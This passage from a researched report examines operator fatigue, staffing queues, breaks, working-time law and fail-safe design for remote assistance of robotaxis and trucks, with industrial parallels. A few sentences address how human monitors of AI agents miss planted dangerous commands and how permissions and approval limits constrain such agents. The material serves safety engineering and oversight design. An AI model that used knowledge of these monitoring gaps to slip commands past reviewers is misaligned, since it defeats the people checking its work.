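| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes on site, by day | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | Questionnaire and manager's assessment before every shift | Phones out of reach, no web browsing, noise-dampening materials |
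| Tesla | About 7.5 active hours, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Random drug and alcohol tests, software that looks for inattention | Not described |
| Waymo | Nine hours in its examples, including 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Agents log out when they need to | Random drug and alcohol tests of 45% of agents every three months | No personal devices |

Aurora's roster averages 42 hours a week and gives people several full days off to recover. But Folkard's accident figures rise both with 12-hour shifts and with each consecutive night, and an Aurora specialist may work four nights in a row. The company does not say whether people alternate between days and nights. Working only nights would not solve the problem, because most people's body clocks never fully adjust. In a 2008 review, Folkard found complete adjustment in fewer than 3% of permanent night workers.

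About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, which is 16 hours ahead of California in winter. If the company's example shifts are in Californian time, an agent in Manila could cover 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. by working from 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. local time. But an agent there who covered 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. would work all night. Waymo does not explain in its letter who covers which hours. The team that handles collisions and other complex events is entirely in the US, so people on night shifts there still do some of the hardest work.

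Most of the fitness checks depend on operators admitting that they are tired. May Mobility asks its agents before each shift whether they are well rested, and then a manager assesses them. It removes tired agents from duty without disciplining them, and Aurora forbids retaliation against people who report fatigue. Tesla says its operators need not continue if they report fatigue, but also that they may be fired for "drowsy or fatigued driving", so a tired operator might reasonably decide not to report it. Tesla also reminds its staff every week to get enough rest, but a reminder cannot help people whose shifts or home life prevent them from resting.

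Drug and alcohol tests, which the letters describe at greater length than fatigue, cannot detect a short night's sleep.

### Breaks, naps and changes of task

May Mobility's agents get a break after every 75 minutes of work. If Tesla's three breaks are evenly spaced, its operators work for almost two hours at a time. In laboratory vigilance tasks, performance usually declines within the first 35 minutes and then levels off, so neither schedule would prevent the decline in someone who had to watch continuously. Remote agents mostly answer requests, so the laboratory results apply to them less directly. Air traffic controllers are a closer comparison, and Britain's rules for them have long required at least 30 minutes of breaks in every two hours of operational duty.

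A ten-minute break may be too short to restore accuracy. A 2022 meta-analysis by Albulescu and colleagues found that breaks of up to ten minutes made people more energetic and less tired, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect on performance was smaller (0.16) and could have been zero. Longer breaks within that limit helped performance more. The studies mostly involved students and office workers, so they cannot show how many bad answers May Mobility's breaks prevent.

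Waymo lets agents log out whenever they feel tired, and its software then reassigns their requests. This makes breaks easy to take, but agents who are short of sleep may not notice that they need one. Waymo also measures agents partly by how quickly they handle requests. Scheduled breaks don't require agents to judge their own condition or choose to leave colleagues with more work.

Aurora's requirement that operators leave the workstation during breaks has some experimental support. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, interrupted a vigilance task with either a rest or another task, and performance recovered most after the rest. Rotating operators between screens may relieve boredom but is a poor substitute for a break.

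None of the letters mentions naps, although Aurora and Waymo both have night shifts. In a NASA study by Rosekind and colleagues (1994), long-haul pilots given a planned 40-minute rest period during the cruise slept for an average of 26 minutes. In the last 90 minutes of flight, nine pilots without the rest period had 120 brief episodes of sleepiness in their brain-wave and eye recordings, compared with 34 among twelve pilots who had it.

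The two-process model predicts a modest benefit from napping. For the night-shift operator described earlier, a 26-minute nap at 03:00 would lower sleep pressure from 0.70 to 0.63, about its level at midnight. The operator would also need time to recover from sleep inertia. An employer should therefore plan for at least an hour of cover per nap and not count the napping operator as available for emergencies.

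### How many agents a fleet needs

Breaks and naps are possible only if enough colleagues remain at their desks. The average number of busy agents is

*busy agents = requests per hour × average handling time in hours*

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff could not do this calculation because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But Waymo said in February 2026 that it had over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any given time. If all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, 70 agents can give each one at most 84 seconds of attention an hour. The fleet has probably grown since then. Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

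The request rates and handling times in the next table are assumptions. The waiting figures come from Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random and any free agent can answer any request.

| Illustrative case | Requests per hour | Handling time | Busy agents | Share of 70 agents | Requests that have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour, 2 requests per vehicle | 6,000 | 30 seconds | 50 | 71% | 0.5% |
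| Busy hour, 2.6 requests per vehicle | 7,800 | 30 seconds | 65 | 93% | 44% |
| Local emergency, 829 vehicles with 6 requests each and the rest with 2 | 9,316 | 60 seconds in the emergency, 30 elsewhere | 119 | 170% | Nearly all, and the queue keeps growing |

A 30% increase in requests takes the system from almost no waiting to frequent waiting. The average delay in the busy hour is still under three seconds, but there is hardly any spare capacity. If an infection kept a tenth of the agents at home, the remaining 63 would have to do the work of 65, and the queue would grow until demand fell.

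In an ordinary hour, staffing looks sufficient for the vehicles, but the pace may exhaust the agents. Each would answer 86 requests an hour, with an average of 12 seconds between them. Most programmers approve an AI agent's commands at a much slower pace, and the agents could develop the same habit of answering without looking properly. If agents took 45 seconds over each request instead of 30, the fleet would need 75 of them at work, more than the 70 on duty, so a company that wants careful answers has to hire more agents.

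Breaks also increase the number of staff needed. May Mobility's agents spend 84% of their time on site working, so a company with the same schedule would need 84 people on shift to keep 70 at their desks. Waymo does not say whether its 70 includes people on breaks.

The real load could be far lower than in these examples. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. But its agents have different certifications, so a free agent may not be allowed to answer the next request, which makes waiting more likely than the formula predicts.

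### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

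*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the city's account. It cites Waymo's figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, almost two per car. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly describes the stoppages as more than 1,500 robotaxis.) In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

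A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed both delays to the surge in requests, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* adds that mobile data service failed and the cars lost contact with their base, which could have stranded some of them no matter how many agents were free.

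No one has suggested that Waymo's agents were tired or inattentive that evening. Waymo's staffing was based on different cars needing help at different times, and the blackout made hundreds need it at once. The blackout also raised the number of 911 calls to about 40% above an average day. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the Waymo line five times over four hours without getting an effective response.

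Waymo told the hearing that it can increase the number of agents as demand rises, but could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. It is also giving its cars information about power cuts so that they send fewer confirmation requests. This is probably the more effective change, because calling in more agents takes time, while software can reduce requests from every car at once. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre if necessary. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

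### Handover and sick leave

The shifts in Waymo's example overlap by an hour. The company gives no reason, but an overlap lets the incoming agent learn about unusual conditions, such as a closed bridge, before the outgoing agent leaves. Individual requests last seconds, so agents have little else to hand over. The team that responds to collisions may need much more time for a handover, because an incident can outlast a shift.

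At Texas City, the night shift's lead operator left about an hour before his shift ended, according to the Chemical Safety Board. The day operator at the control board had a brief log entry that did not explain what the night crew had done to the unit. Even a well-rested replacement would have started the shift without knowing the state of the plant.

The best evidence on structured handover comes from hospitals. In a 2014 study at nine hospitals, Starmer and colleagues trained junior doctors to give information about each patient in a fixed order: how ill the patient was, a summary, what still needed doing, and what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then repeated the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, although the study compared periods before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed. Control room operators could use much the same list to hand over faults, disabled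 alarms and unfinished procedures.

The seven letters contain no information on whether remote staff are paid when they are ill. Paid sick leave removes one reason to hide an illness, but a conscientious agent may still come in if an absence would leave colleagues with a queue they can't handle. A sick-leave policy therefore also depends on having spare staff. Large centres need proportionally fewer spare staff to cover unrelated absences, but they lose that advantage when an infection spreads through the team. Splitting the team between sites or rooms is therefore useful too.

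### The room

Aurora's limit on irrelevant conversation is consistent with the evidence that intermittent speech harmed performance more than any other sound. May Mobility's separate, noise-dampened area should help for the same reason. Phone bans remove the distraction behind the Tempe crash, but they leave agents with nothing to do when requests are rare. A company with a small fleet may therefore need to provide a pastime, such as the quiz suggested earlier.

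No letter gives a noise level, temperature or lighting standard. Companies could start with ISO 11064, the international standard for designing control centres, which has a part on these conditions. The studies of temperature give no reason to keep a control room colder than an ordinary office. Computers that need colder air can have a separate room, which would also keep their fan noise away from the operators and prevent the control room from heating up if the computers' cooling fails.

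Bright light makes people more alert at night, but near the end of a night shift it can delay the body clock or make it harder to fall asleep at home. It can also cause glare on screens. Adjustable lamps that operators set brighter early in the night and dimmer later are a sensible compromise, though dim light at 05:00 may make a sleepy operator even less alert.

### Laws that limit hours and laws that require competence

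US nuclear plants have the most specific limits on working hours. Under the federal rules in 10 CFR Part 26, control-room operators may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and must normally have at least ten hours off between shifts. Plants must also either give operators on 12-hour shifts an average of 2.5 days off a week or keep their average working week to no more than 54 hours. The Texas City operators' 84-hour weeks would have broken these rules, while Aurora's roster would satisfy them. The limits could change, because an executive order of May 2025 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026.

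US airline rules take more account of the body clock. The maximum duty period for a two-pilot crew ranges from 9 to 14 hours, depending on the start time and the number of flights. Pilots may not work more than three nights in a row unless each night includes a chance to rest for at least two hours in suitable accommodation. Aurora's runs of four nights would break this rule. An airline can depart from the limits if the regulator approves a *fatigue risk management system*, which must collect data and be at least as safe as the limits. Aurora and Nuro use similar terms for their own programmes, but neither says that a regulator has to approve them.

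Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, and its recommendations concern general safety benchmarks rather than working hours. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licences, permits and training among the standards for remote staff, but not working hours. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that the rules also require companies to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. Companies must therefore staff their telephone lines, but this requirement does not prevent them from using exhausted people.

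In Europe, limits on hours come mainly from employment law. The EU's Working Time Directive requires at least 11 hours' rest a day and caps the average week at 48 hours. It limits night work with special hazards or heavy mental strain to eight hours in any 24. Whether a remote agent's job counts as heavy mental strain depends on national law. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025 under a five-year trial, and its general Working Time Act limits employees to eight hours a day, or ten if the average stays at eight. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licensing system for companies that run vehicles without a responsible person on board, but it does not itself set a maximum shift, so ordinary working-time law applies.

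Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits working hours, but an employer would struggle to argue that a lone operator in the twelfth hour of a fourth night shift has the necessary support. Article 14 also normally requires two people to separately verify each match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

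These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars and lorries come under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so Articles 14 and 26 will not directly cover a robotaxi's remote staff even then.

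## Systems that stay safe when the operator fails

Good schedules and fitness checks make operator failures rarer, but some operators will still be asleep, overloaded or wrong when they need to respond. Designers can plan for this by requiring that an absent, late or wrong response cannot cause harm unless at least one other protection also fails.

### How much credit an operator gets

Engineers in the chemical and oil industries limit how much protection they assume a person provides. They give each protection a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. For an operator responding to an alarm, this is the human error probability. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a typical figure of 0.1 in a well-designed system. It accepts that 0.01 may be achievable, but only if a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps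 reviewing them.

A company that claims the probability of an operator failing to respond correctly to an alarm is below 0.1 has to treat the alarm and the operator together as safety equipment. The alarm should be independent of the ordinary control system, look different from other alarms and stay visible while active. The operator needs a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and the company should verify its claims about the operator's workload and performance.

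These figures are conventions more than measurements. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a guide for inspectors, uses the same dividing line of 0.1 but does not cover how to estimate an operator's reliability. It notes that methods such as HEART require expertise and are open to user error. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, observed that the relevant international standard gives "little or no help" with human factors.

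Suppose a control fault starts to overfill a fuel tank once every ten years. An operator should respond to a high-level alarm, and an automatic shutoff that fails once in 100 demands provides a further protection. With an operator who fails one time in ten, the tank overflows

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year*

or once in 10,000 years. The table shows how the result depends on the operator.

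| Operator's chance of failing | Average time between overflows | Without the automatic shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (best case) | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.1 (typical) | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.5 (roughly the revised HEART estimate for the unwell operator at 03:00) | 2,000 years | 20 years |
| 1 (the alarm never sounds) | 1,000 years | 10 years |

Claiming an operator failure probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1 cuts the tank's calculated overflow rate tenfold without any change to the equipment. If the company's limit is one overflow in 100,000 years, the claim also saves it the cost of another protection. But a small amount of unfit time can invalidate the claim. If unfit operators fail half the time, being unfit for 2% of their hours accounts for the whole 0.01, even if they never fail when fit.

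The multiplication also assumes that the protections fail independently. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, causing a large explosion. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the control room's level alarms never sounded, and a separate high-level switch also failed. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that followed, does not count an alarm as protection if it relies on the gauge whose failure started the overfill, or an operator's response if it relies on a valve or pump that has already failed to stop the flow. When the alarm comes through the ordinary control system, the company can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk, however good the operator is.

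Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the planted commands early in a session, so by the same arithmetic they reduced the risk from dangerous commands by a factor of only 1.2.

### Response-time budgets

An operator who makes the right decision too late has also failed. The *process safety time* is the time between a fault and the resulting harm if nobody acts. Akintoye and Harrow say in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* that designers often give too little attention to this time and to how long the operator needs to respond.

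A response-time budget lists every step that has to fit in the time available. In this illustrative example, the fuel tank will overflow 15 minutes after it reaches the alarm level.

| Step | Rested operator | Degraded operator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the sensor registers the level and triggers the alarm | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Alert: the operator notices the alarm | 0.5 | 2 |
| Orientation: the operator works out which tank is filling and why | 3 | 7 |
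| Decision: the operator chooses what to do | 1 | 2.5 |
| Action: the operator finds and uses the right control | 2 | 3 |
| System response: the valve closes and the flow stops | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 18 |

Both operators make the same decision, but the rested operator stops the flow five minutes before the deadline and the degraded operator stops it three minutes after. The equipment takes 3.5 of the 15 minutes available, which leaves 11.5 for the operator. The rested operator uses 6.5 minutes, so anyone who takes more than 77% longer than that will be too late.

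The degraded operator spends half of the extra time on orientation. A display that identifies the tank and the right valve could save more time than a louder alarm, which could save at most a minute and a half. The Buncefield guidance covers similar practical points about responding to an overflow, such as where the operator will be when the alert arrives and whether anyone can reach the valve safely.

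*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time. If the company applied that rule to people, the limit here would be 7.5 minutes, and even the rested operator would respond too late. A lower alarm setting would allow more time but would also produce more alarms that need no action.

On the road, people have only a few seconds to respond to a failure. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the median one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Getting an answer takes "a matter of seconds" in total. At 35 mph, a car travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds and 78 metres in five seconds, so the agent's thinking time matters much more than the distance to an overseas centre. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting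 that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of none that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Waymo says it does not rely on agents to avoid collisions, which fits Bainbridge's advice to leave fast failures to automatic systems.

### Requests and safe defaults

In Aurora's reply to Markey, Interiano says that if a remote specialist does not respond to a truck's request "for whatever reason", the truck's safety should not be affected. The truck would instead carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that a system enters when it cannot safely continue. The truck should end up parked out of the way whether the specialist is asleep, the queue is long or the connection is broken. Aurora describes this as a design requirement and gives no test results.

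A late answer needs a different safeguard, because an agent may correctly say that a lane is clear but a cyclist could enter it before the answer arrives. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands, and Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is happening.

An operator does not have to watch continuously if the vehicle can request help, but this works only when the automation detects that it needs help. Uber's software in Tempe kept reclassifying the pedestrian and never requested help. A vehicle that does not detect its own errors needs a separate system to catch them, such as the Volvo emergency braking that Uber had switched off.

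The requests also change as the automation improves. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but account for about 6% now, because its cars have become better at avoiding them. If the remaining requests are more varied, agents will get less practice with each type.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping by default can be dangerous because a stopped vehicle can be a hazard. In both BlueCruise crashes, cars travelling at more than 70 mph hit stationary vehicles. In the San Francisco blackout, a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Even if stopping is safe for one car, it may be unsafe when hundreds do it at once. Markey's office adds that the companies' plans assume a vehicle can get off the road without advice.

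Some companies have tools for moving a car that has stopped in a bad place. If a Waymo car is stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, although the company said in February 2026 that it had never used this outside training. Tesla's agents can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. But these tools make safety depend on the operator again, because a car stranded in a fast lane stays there if nobody responds. Agents will also rarely practise this on a real road.

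The objection is a good reason to choose the stopping place carefully and start looking for it early. Suppose a truck travelling at 65 mph detects a road closure three kilometres ahead, which it will reach in about 103 seconds, and asks for advice. If pulling off the road takes 40 seconds, the truck can wait about a minute for an answer before it has to begin. If it waits longer, it might have to stop in its lane.

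Other systems need different defaults. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. A chemical plant can shut down, but someone then has to restart it, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. Pausing an AI coding agent is usually harmless, but pausing it halfway through a database change can leave the data unusable.

### The Waymo school-bus case

It can be harder to protect a system against a wrong answer from its operator than against no answer. Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says the January 2026 incident in Austin casts doubt on this. In that incident, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote agent wrongly told it that this was not a school bus with active signals. The NTSB says five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

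The NTSB has not explained why the car accepted the answer. Waymo says its cars reject suggested paths that are unsafe under current conditions. A check like that could stop a car from driving into a cyclist. It may be much less useful for factual questions, because those arise when the car's software has low confidence in its own answer.

An independent check would need other evidence. The car could keep checking for the bus's stop arms and stay stopped while any camera detected them. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm a "no", while a single "yes" would be enough to keep the car stopped. Cars would then wait longer behind vehicles that only look like school buses.

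The car's own software may also have been a poor check on an agent who told it to go. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes earlier cases in which software alone was to blame. Waymo's cars had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in the late summer of 2025, some cars wrongly concluded that they were in the way and drove past school buses that had their lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, about two months before the incident with the remote agent. It is not known whether a remaining fault of this kind contributed to that incident.

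Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations happened after it. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB is also investigating a violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB has not announced a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

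### Backup operators, workload limits and reduced autonomy

A second operator can catch some of the first operator's wrong answers. Because two people's failures are often linked, the second should answer without seeing the first's answer. Even then, a blurred image could mislead both.

Limiting operators' workload also helps. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE advises companies to prioritise alarms and to present no more of them than an operator can act on. A system can suppress minor alarms during an emergency, but someone must make sure they are restored afterwards.

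A limit on approvals works only if the excess requests can safely wait. If a reviewer is limited to judging 100 commands a day, the system should hold the 101st until someone is available. Approving it automatically would remove the protection on the busiest days, though holding it will put pressure on managers to raise the limit.

When no fit operator is available, the employer can restrict what the system does, much as Zoox plans to take robotaxis out of service when its agents are too busy. A coding agent could lose permission to change live systems overnight, and an autonomous truck could avoid routes with frequent closures. Making the system ask for permission more often would be counterproductive because it would give an unfit operator more work. These restrictions depend on the employer knowing that the operator is unfit, and monitors miss some cases. Simple triggers, such as the number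 of hours on shift, are less precise but harder to evade.

### Planted test events

Engineers test a shutoff valve by triggering it. The Buncefield guidance recommends developing a comparable test for people who are part of a safeguard. Airports already have such a test, called *threat image projection*. Many X-ray machines insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener should report it, and the system then shows that the threat was fictional.

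In 2016 Meuter and Lacherez published an analysis of four months of tests in which working airport screeners had to detect planted threats. Screeners detected fewer threats during longer shifts with many bags per minute, and the decline in these shifts appeared within the first ten minutes. The researchers did not control how busy the airport was, so other features of busy periods may have contributed. But the study measured misses during real work, which almost no research on driver vigilance does.

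Planted threats may also improve detection by making threats less rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. In 2013 the same research group reported that 125 newly trained US airport screeners also did worse when threats were rare. The screeners improved after a session in which half the bags contained threats and they received feedback on every answer. Everyone did the sessions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

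A planted image tests little beyond whether the screener recognises a threat on the screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and searches by hand.

Showing that an operator's failure probability is low also takes many tests. If an operator passes 29 in a row, we can be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.1. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01, the operator must pass 299 in a row, which takes almost six years at one test a week. A company can combine results from many operators, but this gives only the team's average. The company should also analyse night shifts separately.

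A robotaxi company could test its agents by mixing recorded requests, including some with school buses, into their normal queue without sending the answers to any vehicle. Waymo and Tesla already review samples of real requests, but a random sample may contain few or no dangerous ones. The company should count false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise, an agent who fears losing certification, which Waymo withdraws immediately for mistakes, could pass every test by always telling the car to stay put.

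Engineers can test a self-driving car's defences against operator failure by withholding, delaying or falsifying the operator's answers on a closed track. They could park a school bus with its stop arms out, answer "No" to the car's query about it, and see whether the car moves.
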